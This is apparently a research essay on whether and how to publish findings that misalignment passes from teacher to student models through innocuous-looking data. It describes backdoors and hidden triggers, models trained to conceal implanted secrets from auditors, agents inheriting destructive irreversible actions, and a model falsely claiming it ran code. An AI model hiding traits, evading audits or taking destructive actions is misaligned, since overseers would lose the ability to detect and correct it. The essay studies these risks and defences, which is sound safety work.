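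The method separated five specially trained models from well-behaved controls, after ten other ways of provoking the behaviour had failed. It also worked on an unintended fault. A recent Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After training on 5 per cent of the available weights, it showed this behaviour at 64 per cent of the level that full training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model.

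Kane and colleagues say that their method creates no new opportunity for attack because it requires access to the model's weights, and anyone with that access can already fine-tune the whole model to behave as badly as they like. This is a better argument than citing earlier work, because it explains why an attacker gains nothing by switching to the new method, and readers can follow the reasoning without trusting the researchers' judgement.

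The argument covers only people who want to bring out bad behaviour. Kane and colleagues go further and say they see no way the method enables harm that ordinary fine-tuning did not. But Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about detection systems applies here, because someone who wanted to conceal a behaviour could learn from a published audit what auditors look for. This risk is probably worth taking for a good audit. The expected benefit of this one is plausible but unproven, since Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, or compared it with other methods under realistic conditions.

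### Papers without a statement

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained GPT-2 models on number sequences written by a sycophantic teacher model, which agreed with users' false statements. The student models became sycophantic too, quite suddenly, once the number of examples passed a certain point. Vir and Bhatnagar warn that an attacker could use the technique, but their paper has no ethics or impact statement, and they neither weigh the danger against the benefits of publication nor explain why it should not worry readers.

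Their evidence for general damage to the student models is also less clear than their warning suggests. On public tests, truthfulness and safety scores fell in most students, including those trained on numbers from an ordinary model. Reasoning scores fell by about a quarter in every student. Much of the loss may therefore come from training a small model on lists of numbers, regardless of which model generated them.

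An earlier version of the study by Askin and colleagues, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, links to a public dataset but has no impact statement between its conclusion and references. It ends with the researchers' hope that others will use the findings to monitor unwanted traits and block them before they spread. The experiments support this hope fairly well, because they showed that a well-behaved teacher could bring misaligned students almost back to normal.

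A paper without a statement can contain better evidence for publishing than a paper with one. Askin and colleagues tested a repair, while König and colleagues only suggested defences. An editor would therefore learn little about which papers do more good than harm by counting statements. Still, when a statement is missing, readers have to work out the case for publishing themselves, and nobody has publicly committed to a view of what could go wrong.

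### What conferences require

Conferences influence whether researchers write these statements. NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist, which appears in the distillation paper by Cui and colleagues. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and briefly justify the answer. The questions include whether the paper discusses both the positive and negative effects the work could have on society, and whether it describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse.

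Answering "not applicable" to the first question means that the work has no effect on society, and the authors are supposed to explain why. That answer would be hard to defend for a paper on the transfer of misalignment, whose introduction normally explains why the subject matters for safety. It is easier to defend for a general improvement in distillation, although Cui and colleagues discussed their method's risks anyway.

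"Not applicable" is a much more natural answer to the question about safeguards, which concerns released data and models. Researchers who release neither can give this answer honestly even if their methods section describes every step needed to reproduce the work. A reader who saw only the answer might think that the paper posed no risk, when it means that the researchers released no data or models that needed safeguards. Vetter and colleagues' decision not to release their misaligned models would count as a safeguard under this question, but answering it would not lead them to consider how much their written methods reveal.

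ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks for an impact statement and offers a standard sentence for authors who see no consequences that need special mention. This saves time for the many papers that raise no concern, but it also means a paper can include a statement without anyone having thought hard about misuse. Both conferences can make researchers address the subject, but reviewers can't tell from a ticked box or a standard sentence whether the benefits are real.

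### Different words for the same result

Researchers' choice of words can make the same finding seem like a warning, a method of attack or a way of measuring risk. König and colleagues present their study as "quantifying" transfer, but call what they found a vulnerability and report an "attack success rate". This rate is the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response. The term comes from research on people who try to get round a model's safeguards, but nobody had attacked these student models during training. König and colleagues also call the trait a backdoor, which usually means a behaviour that waits for a trigger, although they measured a general loss of refusal.

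Vir and Bhatnagar use much stronger language for a similar experiment. They call the teacher's number sequences "poison", the process an "attack", and the result "corruption". They write that an attacker could "silently spread undesirable traits through any AI system". Their experiments used one small model from 2019, with teacher and student built from the same base, so the results do not support a claim about "any AI system".

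The strong language also affects how they interpret their measurements. Vir and Bhatnagar compared how far the weights of two students had moved from their starting point, one trained on the sycophantic teacher's numbers and one on ordinary numbers. Each had moved by about 40 to 45 units, and they ended about 35 units apart. The researchers conclude that the two had moved in very similar directions and that this demonstrates the attack's stealth. But by ordinary geometry, the angle θ between the two movements satisfies

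cos θ = (a² + b² − d²) ÷ (2ab)

where a and b are the distances each student moved and d is the distance between them at the end. With these figures, the angle is somewhere between 46 and 52 degrees. Two unrelated movements among so many weights would be almost at right angles, so the students did have something in common. But they were far from identical, and another of the paper's own analyses shows them moving in opposite directions along one axis. A researcher looking for a way to detect the sycophantic student could have described the same numbers as encouraging.

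Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, show how a worrying finding can be described more precisely. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text, and compared ordinary students with control models that had not learned from the teacher. Where the students clearly took something from the teacher, their agreement with it often rose more on its mistakes than on its correct answers. The researchers call this negative asymmetric transfer and define it as

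increase in agreement when the teacher is right < increase in agreement when the teacher is wrong

The name is clumsy, but readers can check whether the inequality holds. Checking whether a model is "corrupt" would first require a definition of the word. Mason-Williams and colleagues worded the result carefully and still say that it raises safety concerns.

Some press accounts use more dramatic language than the research. Cloud and colleagues titled their *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nature Asia's press release changed "transmit" to "leak", which makes the process sound more like an accident but keeps the meaning. Live Science took its headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, from a single reply by a misaligned student. The reply is real, but a reader could easily take it as typical, and it doesn't show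 how often students give such answers. Vir and Bhatnagar's paper makes a broader claim about what an attacker could do than either headline does.

A paper's wording affects both the benefits and the risks of publishing it, even though it does not change what a reader could do with the methods. Calling an ordinary measurement an attack may attract people looking for one and lead developers to spend time on a threat that the experiments do not demonstrate. If a paper calls a working attack a diagnostic, reviewers may not ask about safeguards when they otherwise would have.

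### Claims that match the evidence

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) proposes to remedy such mismatches by having researchers state at the start which of three levels of evidence they intend to provide. The proposal applies to studies that describe a model's failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and it covers work on emergent misalignment. The examples in the table apply the paper's levels to transfer between models.

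| Level | What the evidence shows | Example | What it can help to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A model does something at a measured rate under stated conditions | Students of an unsafe teacher comply with more harmful requests | Monitoring, further study, disclosure |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in plausible use | A student in a medical product leads patients to make dangerous choices | Limits on deployment, regulation |
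| Causal | A particular factor produces the behaviour | Removing a vector from the teacher stops the transfer | Safety claims that must hold in new conditions |

A study does not have to address these levels in order. For example, it might identify the cause of a behaviour that has never harmed anyone. Gupta and colleagues object only when researchers make a claim at one level and offer evidence from another.

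By this standard, König and colleagues provide good behavioural evidence and some causal evidence, since their students differed only in how strongly the researchers had steered the teacher. They did not use a random vector for comparison, so they cannot be sure that the loss of refusal itself passed from teacher to student. Vetter and colleagues compared their chosen features with random ones, so they have a stronger case that those features cause misaligned answers. None of these papers provides functional evidence of transfer, because none examines a student in real use.

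Gupta and colleagues also show how much a reported rate of misalignment can depend on how it is measured. When they rescored the same responses, including some from Kaczér and colleagues' study of defences, with different judging models and slightly different scoring rules, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers were then scored as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore mean little unless the same study includes a suitable control. Vetter and colleagues' comparison of ranked and random documents is still informative because the same judge scored both, but a small difference between its figures and another laboratory's is not enough to support a conclusion.

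One objection to the proposal is that demands for better evidence can delay action on a serious danger. Gupta and colleagues accept that this happened with tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, incident reports and outside evaluation, and that people can act early on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled. Others object that strict standards could discourage the exploratory work that finds new problems. Gupta and colleagues agree that such work is valuable and ask only that researchers label it as exploratory. Both replies are convincing up to a point, though headlines may leave out the label.

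The same discipline would improve the statements about publication. König and colleagues' experiments support the behavioural claim that "our students gave more unsafe answers", but "the benefits outweigh the risk" is a claim about effects in the world. It would need evidence that a developer made a safer decision or that a defence worked better because of the paper. Researchers will rarely have that evidence when they publish, but they could say which benefits they have tested, which they only expect, and what a hostile reader would be unable to do even with the paper.

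## What researchers withhold and what it costs

Researchers can publish a finding about transfer but withhold parts of the work. This withholds them from everyone, including people who want to check the result or build a defence on it. The table lists the options from mildest to strictest.

| What the researchers do | What an attacker lacks | What a checker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Test a harmless trait in place of a dangerous one | A worked example of the dangerous case | Evidence that the dangerous case behaves the same way |
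| Report totals in place of harmful outputs | Ready-made harmful text | A way to judge the scoring |
| Omit prompts or settings | A short cut past trial and error | A way to tell a failed repetition from a false result |
| Keep data or weights private | Files that work at once | The chance to find flaws in the files |
| Give access on request | Anonymous access | Quick access, or any access if the researchers refuse |
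| Warn developers before publishing | A head start on developers | A few months |
| Delay publication | Time | Time |
| Publish nothing | The finding, until somebody else makes it | The finding |

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous traits

Many papers on subliminal learning use harmless traits, such as a liking for owls, for practical reasons as well as caution. Dubiński and colleagues were worried about secret loyalties, in which a model behaves well except when it can quietly promote the interests of a particular person or government. Such misalignment is hard to produce and measure reliably, so they instead studied a teacher model that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and 0.0 per cent of prompts with men's names.

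A behaviour can therefore pass to a student together with the condition that sets it off. An attacker who reads this research still has no example of a secret loyalty that transfers, but developers don't know whether one would transfer. A model with a secret loyalty has to judge when it can act unnoticed, which is much more complicated than recognising a name.

Madl argues that harmless cases can stand in for dangerous ones. Some of the traits in Madl's single-word experiments were preferences for commercial brands or information outlets. Even when the name of the brand or outlet was left out of the training signal, the student's probability of producing it rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its earlier level. The preference had passed through other words with similar entries in the model's output table, which holds the weights that turn the model's internal activity into a probability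 for each word. This route depends on the entries, not on what the name refers to. Madl found no difference between brands and riskier subjects at the level of these entries, so did not test the riskier ones.

The argument has some support, since five offensive words from a public blocklist passed to student models by the same route. But Madl avoided names connected with geopolitics or protected groups, so the claim about them is inferred from the mechanism. A model's safety training might also affect how it treats a dangerous subject, and a test on brands would not show that.

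Stand-ins can also make a danger look worse than it is. Madl imitated a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour with harmless requests that carried an arbitrary "restricted" label. Audits of the finished model did not uncover the rule. Madl suggests that a real version might be easier to detect, because it would interfere with refusals the model had learned in safety training.

Madl publishes a tool that detects single-word traits, a way of removing them, and the materials for repeating the harmless experiments. Madl withholds the code for installing a trait of the user's choice, the settings for doing so, and any ranking of possible targets. These omissions seem well chosen, because the withheld material would help an attacker most and few defenders need it. But anyone who doubts that brands are a good stand-in for riskier subjects would have to rebuild much of this material to check.

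### Totals, prompts and settings

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, had a harder choice because they studied a dangerous trait directly. They gave a teacher model a malicious instruction, had it write only numbers, and trained students on increasing amounts of its output. Language models judged the students' answers to 300 open questions and rated 10.7 per cent unsafe when the dataset was small and 33.7 per cent when it was four times as large, compared with 2.0 per cent for students of an ordinary teacher.

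Dong and colleagues studied whether tests on a student model can reveal a difference caused by its teacher's hidden instruction. Their paper includes the malicious instruction. They argue that readers could hardly audit the work without seeing the instruction and the test questions, though they accept that people could misuse both. To limit the risk, they kept answers short, reported mainly totals and showed only brief excerpts. They also ask other researchers to handle material from harmful experiments separately, to remove usable harmful content from public examples, and never to deploy a model trained from a harmful teacher.

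The researchers seem right to have printed the instruction. Almost anyone can tell a model to be malicious, so leaving out the wording would hardly slow an attacker. Anyone checking the result needs the exact wording, because a milder instruction might produce a less malicious teacher model and a different result.

A less obvious problem with reporting only a total, such as "33.7 per cent", is that readers cannot tell whether the judges counted rude or odd answers as unsafe. Gupta and colleagues' rescoring experiment showed how much such rates can depend on the choice of judge. Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by having five people rate the answers blind, and the majority vote was that 38.0 per cent were unsafe. Readers still can't rescore the answers themselves, but the agreement makes the total much easier to trust.

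Missing settings are worse for people checking a result, because transfer is sensitive to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect rises and then falls as the adapter grows, and that it often disappears when the test conversations differ in form from the training data. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, student models trained only on the teacher's text learned the correct format for answers to the arbitrary network task but none of the skill. They learned the skill only when they also trained on the teacher's probabilities. Somebody who repeats an experiment with slightly different settings may find no effect and wrongly conclude that the original result was false.

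Omitting settings from a paper can hinder someone checking its result more than it hinders an attacker. An attacker without the settings can try one combination after another and keep whatever works. A checker who did this would learn that the effect occurs under some settings, but not whether it appears under the conditions the paper claims.

Full descriptions, by contrast, let later groups check a result with little extra work. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* repeated the version of the experiment in which the teacher writes code. It reused templates from earlier work, applied a stricter filter, and found that the preference still passed to the student.

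### Unreleased data and models

In the impact statement of their paper on defences during training, Kaczér and colleagues say that releasing code and aggregate results can support defensive research, but that harmful training data and highly "attack-relevant" details "may warrant" additional safeguards. They do not say which details they mean or what the safeguards should be.

They followed the advice to be open by releasing their code and listing their training settings. The advice to be cautious had little relevance, because the harmful datasets they used came from earlier research groups. They also admit that someone could reverse their method for choosing protective examples to look for harmful ones. Publishing the method still seems reasonable, since companies that sell fine-tuning can't use it otherwise, and the harmful data an attacker would look for already exist.

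Vetter and colleagues withheld their misaligned models and datasets, which denies attackers ready-made files but also prevents anyone else from running new tests on those models. A model that someone else rebuilds may behave differently. By contrast, *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for scientific research and applies it to subliminal learning, promises to make all its datasets public, including deliberately unsafe answers about laboratory situations. Researchers in this small field evidently don't share a rule about what to release.

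### What the controls revealed about AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by moving files or closing accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a student agent could inherit its teacher's tendency to take destructive, irreversible actions, such as deleting a file instead of archiving it. They trained the student on the teacher's plans for safe tasks, after removing every plan in which their filter detected a sign of destruction. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and recorded whether its first real action was destructive.

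In the single-turn test, the agent has to commit to a plan at once. The destructive teacher's student chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, against 1.2 per cent for the original model. The teacher's habit appears to explain only part of this difference, because students of two harmless teachers also chose destructive actions more often than the original model. Students of the random control, a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks, did so 16.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 6.9 per cent for students of the format-matched control, which had learned the destructive teacher's tasks in the same format, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

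These control students had no destructive habit to inherit. Dang and colleagues think the training taught them to commit to a single action immediately, which counted against them on the test whenever that action happened to be destructive. They therefore built a second test in which an agent could look things up before acting without penalty, and its actions took effect.

| Model | Destructive first action, single turn | Destructive first action, free to investigate | Episodes ending in destruction |
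|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When investigation was free, the destructive teacher's student chose a destructive action as its first step 21.7 percentage points more often than the original model did. For the two controls, the increase was only 1.9 and 1.7 points. This is good evidence that the habit itself passed to the student. The results in the last column are less clear, because the format-matched control also ended more episodes in destruction than the original model did.

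The results also varied widely by chance. Three training runs gave single-turn rates of 59.8, 37.8 and 8.8 per cent. When the researchers removed one destructive plan that their filter had missed, the lowest rate rose to 27.8 per cent, although the removal should, if anything, have made the student safer.

Dang and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim after further tests. They had based it on how their settings ranked, but those settings differed in many ways at once, so they ran a new experiment that changed only the number of harmless alternatives open to the agent. The student's rate of destructive first actions fell from 82.7 per cent with one alternative to 35.5 per cent with the full set, but the original model's rate also fell, from 77.2 to 1.2 per cent. The student became less destructive because of how the researchers framed the tasks, not because the inherited habit had weakened.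 An apparent difference between passing the habit from a small model to a larger one and the reverse also disappeared when they increased the number of tasks from 20 to 100.

The researchers caught these mistakes themselves, so the case does not prove that outsiders would have caught them. The claim they withdrew was also not about whether transfer happens. But anyone looking for such a mistake would need the tasks, the controls and the results of individual runs. Dang and colleagues have released the code, tasks, agents' records and logs for their main experiments. If they had published only the comparison between 35.5 and 1.2 per cent, a developer might have used the single-turn test to evaluate a defence and concluded that the defence stopped transfer when it had only made agents less hasty.

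Control models of this kind contain nothing dangerous, so researchers who keep a harmful teacher's data private can usually still release everything about the controls. That would preserve much of a checker's ability to find errors while helping an attacker very little.

### Rebuilding what a paper leaves out

Withholding code or data protects people only while recreating the missing material takes time and skill, and AI agents can now do some of that work. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents reproduce research, using 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose one published result in advance and asked four agents to reproduce it within a set tolerance.

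| What the original researchers had released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 15% |

Each agent tried each paper only once, and each row covers 33 or 34 papers, so the difference between the first two rows could be chance. The effect of missing code is clearer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent that did best when everything was available, fell from 41 to 12 per cent when it had to write the code itself, so leaving out code still stops these agents most of the time.

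Withholding material probably stops an attacker less often than the table suggests. Salunkhe and colleagues counted a success only when an agent matched the published figure, whereas an attacker needs only something that works. On papers that came with code but no weights, the two best agents got at least a verified partial result about two thirds of the time. An attempt cost about $12 on average, so an attacker could afford many. Failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing allowance, which suggests the agents often gave up too soon. Their most common mistake was to implement the method without checking it against the paper's numbers, and a competent user could tell them to check.

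Salunkhe and colleagues also tested none of Claude, GPT or Gemini among their four agents because of the cost, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest agents. On the other hand, some of the released code may have been in the agents' training data, which would make the results in the first two rows look better than they should.

Hans and Bilionis (2026) report much greater success in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They had a coding agent rebuild four papers on machine learning for science without the original code, and it matched all 158 of its targets across twelve runs. But the agent chose the targets and decided what counted as a match, under a system that checked whether it had recorded proper evidence. The papers were also several years old, and some of their methods are widely known, so the agent may have learned them before it started.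 A new paper on transfer would therefore be a harder test.

According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a paper on discovering subliminal learning, the AI assistants Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 wrote the code for its experiments and analysis from the researchers' plans. The researchers directed the assistants and reviewed what they wrote. An attacker would have less expert guidance, but a good methods section contains much of the information in such a plan.

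Hardware is not much of an obstacle either, since Dang and colleagues' full set of experiments takes about 24 hours on a single processor. If a paper on transfer describes its method fully, leaving out only the code probably delays a capable attacker by days or weeks, though nobody has measured the delay. Agents also help checkers rebuild missing code, but checkers, unlike attackers, still have to match the original closely.

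Withholding some things should stay effective for longer because an agent cannot recreate them by writing code. For example, an agent cannot reconstruct a company's private model weights from a paper, or get access to a developer's training process by reading about it. As agents improve, withholding will work mainly for scarce resources like these.

### Access on request

Researchers can share sensitive material with people who identify themselves and promise to use it responsibly. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) describes a tool for testing how firmly models refuse dangerous biology requests. It releases the most sensitive material only to people who sign a statement, and its licence forbids harmful use. An attacker can lie, but has to give a name and take a legal risk. People who want to check the results may have to wait, and students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify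 than someone at a large laboratory.

The handling of two bird flu studies showed how hard it is to set up restricted access in a hurry. By 2011, research groups in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials hoped to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, but could not quickly agree on who would qualify or how to deliver the details safely. The board changed its advice after reviewing revised versions in March 2012, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

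Anyone who tried to restrict papers on transfer would face the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender before the first request arrives. Otherwise the comparison with the flu papers is weak, because they had a stronger case for secrecy and a better chance of keeping the secret. Few laboratories could have done the flu work, and the mutations that the board wanted to hide were hard to discover. Transfer experiments use ordinary fine-tuning that thousands of people know how to do, so hiding the methods would protect less. A pandemic could also kill millions of people, whereas a company can usually withdraw or retrain a faulty model that it runs itself.

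### Advance notice

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to repair it. This is called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline encourages the maker to act, and publication lets other researchers check the finding. *BioRefusalAudit* recommends coordinated disclosure for any new mechanism that someone could exploit, but its own findings came out without it because they describe behaviour that ordinary testing can reveal.

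Researchers who study transfer seldom have a single developer to notify, because the weakness is in a training method that many groups use. It's also unclear what developers would do before a disclosure deadline, since nobody releases patches for distillation.

Coordinated disclosure works much better when researchers discover that a particular released model has inherited an unsafe behaviour. They then know whom to tell, and the developer can retrain the model or warn its users. Delaying publication does little to hinder people who want to check the findings, as long as the delay has a fixed end.

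### Delay

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known attempt to delay publication in AI. In February 2019 the company published its paper but only a small version of the model, because it worried about fake text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave other researchers time to study how to detect the text. But a full-size model became available sooner than OpenAI had planned, because two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy in August. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000.

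OpenAI could watch what people did with the small model before it released a larger one. Researchers who study transfer can't learn much this way, because attacks that use clean-looking data would probably go unreported. Their experiments are also much cheaper to copy than GPT-2 was.

Researchers could still publish in stages, announcing a finding first and describing the method some months later. Developers could use the announcement straight away, since they don't need to know the method to choose an unrelated teacher or add good training data. But they would have to believe the finding, and few would have accepted that lists of numbers can pass on misalignment if Cloud and colleagues had given them no way to check. A staged release therefore suits a later result in an established field better than a surprising first one.

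### No publication

Outsiders can't list the researchers who chose to publish nothing, because there is no public record of work that was successfully kept secret. The closest public case is again bird flu. In January 2012, leading researchers stopped the disputed kind of experiment, expecting to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. They announced it, so everyone knew what they had stopped doing and could argue about the conditions for starting again.

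A research group that silently drops a finding on transfer gives others no chance to act on it. Its silence may spare developers an attack, but they may also keep relying on whatever the finding would have shown to be unsafe. Another group that makes the same discovery may release everything without knowing that anyone had thought it too dangerous. Silence is easiest to justify when a result suggests no defence, and even then the researchers can privately tell a developer whose model is directly at risk.

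## Monitoring and independent evaluation as the recommended response

Many papers on transfer end by advising readers to monitor their models and have them evaluated. This advice is hard to disagree with, partly because it can mean several things. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* is more specific than most. Its abstract suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from, and the processes that produced them, as well as how a model behaves. A behavioural test can miss an inherited fault that appears only in situations that were not tested, so a developer who knows that the teacher was misaligned has a reason to keep looking for faults even when the tests find none.

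In practice, "monitoring and evaluation" can refer to any of four checks.

| Check | What it could catch | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the teacher | Faults that a student might inherit | The teacher, and for some tests its weights or probabilities |
| Recording provenance | Risky pairs of related models, and all the students of a teacher that turns out to be faulty | The developer's training records |
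| Testing the student | Faults the student has acquired, if a test brings them out | The student, preferably with copies saved during training |
| Testing by outsiders | Faults the developer overlooked or would rather not report | Whatever the developer or the law allows |

Developers can use provenance records to check whether a teacher and student model are closely related, which is when traits pass most strongly. The records don't detect unsafe behaviour by themselves, but if a company discovers that one of its models cheats on its tasks, it can use good records to find which later models learned from that model.

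According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues also want developers to monitor a model's internal mechanisms. This lets developers test a teacher or student model without relying only on its answers.

### Why a clean dataset is weak evidence

The table leaves out reading or filtering the training data, a check that many developers already perform. Askin and colleagues tested how much this helps when a student writes its own answers and a misaligned teacher scores them. They suspected that the student occasionally wrote bad answers and that the teacher's scores made such answers more common. If so, removing the bad answers before the student learned from them should have stopped the transfer.

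A language model judged every answer during training and discarded any that looked misaligned or incoherent, which removed 15 to 20 per cent of the material. It applied a stricter standard than the researchers used to count misaligned answers in the final test. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the finished students.

| Student | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
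| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The filter made no meaningful difference in any of the three models. It removed bad text but left the teacher's scores for the remaining text, and those scores were evidently enough to pass on the behaviour. The result is therefore less direct evidence about text-only datasets. The filtered number lists of Cloud and colleagues are a better test of those.

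Askin and colleagues further trained student models that they had already made misaligned, using some of the same unsafe answers but with a well-behaved teacher model supplying the probabilities. The share of misaligned answers fell from 75.3 to 3.3 per cent in Llama and from 70.1 to 0.4 per cent in Qwen. Anyone judging those runs by the training data alone would have expected that share to rise.

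These experiments also show that a provenance record has to name every model that supplied text, scores or probabilities. The source of the probabilities matters much more than the writer of the text. A misaligned teacher passed on about as much misalignment even when the well-behaved original model had written the text, and a record that named only the writer would have shown nothing wrong.

Filtering is still worth doing because it removes openly harmful material, but developers learn very little from it about what the student model inherited.

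### Using transfer to expose a teacher

Testing the teacher directly may not work if it has learned to hide its unsafe behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) propose using transfer to get round this. In their method, called Distillation for Incrimination, an auditor trains a benign student on the suspect teacher's answers to everyday questions, then questions the student. If the hidden behaviour transfers more readily than the habit of concealing it, the student will reveal the behaviour.

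The researchers tested the method on 14 teacher models from AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately implanted secrets. Each teacher was a version of Llama-3.3-70B with an odd habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to admit it. The students began as copies of the ordinary Llama model and were trained to match their teachers' output probabilities. The researchers then asked teachers and students 50 questions about themselves, four times each, under three instructions that encouraged openness to different degrees. Another model judged whether each answer revealed the secret.

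| Instruction during questioning | Teachers' answers that revealed the secret | Students' answers that revealed the secret |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4% | 16% |
| Encouraging honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asking directly | 22% | 65% |

The comparison slightly favours the students, because each student's figure is the best from several copies saved during training, while each teacher had only one chance. Prasanna and colleagues report that the result does not depend on this choice. They also had a practical reason for using the best copy. Some students revealed more as training began and less later, possibly because they learned the secret quickly and the concealment more slowly. An auditor who questioned only the finished student could miss the point in training when it revealed the most.

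A student model pressed to confess might make up a secret. To test this, the researchers trained a student on a teacher with no secret and compared its answers with all 14 secrets. For 12 of them, at most 1.5 per cent of answers matched at any point in training. The rate was 16.5 per cent for each of the other two, compared with 97 and 100 per cent for students whose teachers had those secrets. Most of these false matches came from the wording of the question, since the Llama model gave some of them before any distillation.

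The extra confessions also helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for. A language model given three randomly chosen answers to the direct question identified at least the topic of the secret 78 per cent of the time for students and 38 per cent for teachers.

One secret was a habit of becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. The training data contained only single exchanges, so they could not show this habit developing. The students still described it in over 80 per cent of their answers to the direct question, compared with 22.5 per cent for the teacher. For the 14 secrets together, removing every training example that displayed the relevant habit did not significantly reduce confessions. Most of what the students revealed had therefore reached them through subliminal learning.

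The researchers first hoped to distil a powerful suspect model into a weaker, unrelated one that they could trust. But when the student was a much smaller Llama model, it revealed the secret in only 18 per cent of answers to the direct question, less often than the teachers themselves did. The researchers now suggest using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student, saved before its last stage of training. Such a student is closely enough related for the method to work, but an early version of a very capable model might already be able to hide things.

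The method also did poorly on teachers that had learned concealment through a different training technique. These teachers revealed their secrets in 0.3 per cent of answers, and their students did so in 7 per cent. This training may have taught stronger concealment, or it may have damaged the teachers' knowledge of their own habits, leaving little for the students to inherit. Prasanna and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. A tool that puts a model's internal activity into words named the secret 32 to 41 per cent of the time in the first group of teachers, but only 5 or 6 per cent in this one.

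The researchers fear that more capable models could recognise when they are being tested and hide their unsafe behaviour. None of the teacher models did this, and the researchers say that no model available for experiments does it reliably, so the most important case remains untested.

Even so, the method is a good reason to have published the basic findings on transfer, because an auditor can use them to choose which student model to train.

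### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Questioning a student model works only if it can describe what it inherited. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents STIFLE, a method that searches the student's weights without anyone needing to know the trait in advance. It assumes that a teacher model's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, whereas useful skills vary with the task. For example, summarising news and solving mathematics problems use different skills, but a teacher model with a preference for owls transmits that preference through both.

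The auditor takes several datasets from the same teacher and uses each to fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model. Each run changes the weights by some amount, Δ. For any direction v in which weights can change, the auditor measures how far each run moved along it, and calculates

inconsistency(v) = variance of the movements ÷ (average movement)²

A trait should have a low inconsistency and a skill a high one. The average change in weights, Δ̄, contains both, and usually more of the skill. To bring out the trait, the method computes

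estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where S records how the changes vary between runs. Multiplying by S⁻¹ in effect divides each part of the average change by its variance.

In an invented example, four runs move 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units along the trait direction and 1, 1, 9 and 9 units along a skill direction. The skill's average movement is five times the trait's, but the variances are 16 for the skill and 0.01 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives the trait a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of about 0.3. The paper proves that the share of the estimate pointing away from the trait is at most about the square of the ratio between the two inconsistencies (each variance divided by its squared average). In this example, that is (0.01 ÷ 0.64)², or roughly 0.02 per cent. The proof assumes that the strength of the trait does not rise and fall with the skill across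 datasets.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with teachers that favoured particular animals. They used ten tasks, including writing code, summarising news and continuing lists of names or minerals. In each test, they estimated the trait's direction in the weights from nine tasks and tried to remove it from a student trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount eliminated the animal preference without reducing performance on the task. Changing the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could notice these mentions without already suspecting an animal preference.

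The paper describes the method as a screening procedure because the calculation always produces some direction, even when there is no trait to find. Someone still has to amplify that direction and recognise any trait in the model's output. A slight tendency to give careless medical advice might be harder to notice than an owl in an answer about France. If the direction is amplified too much, the model produces only nonsense.

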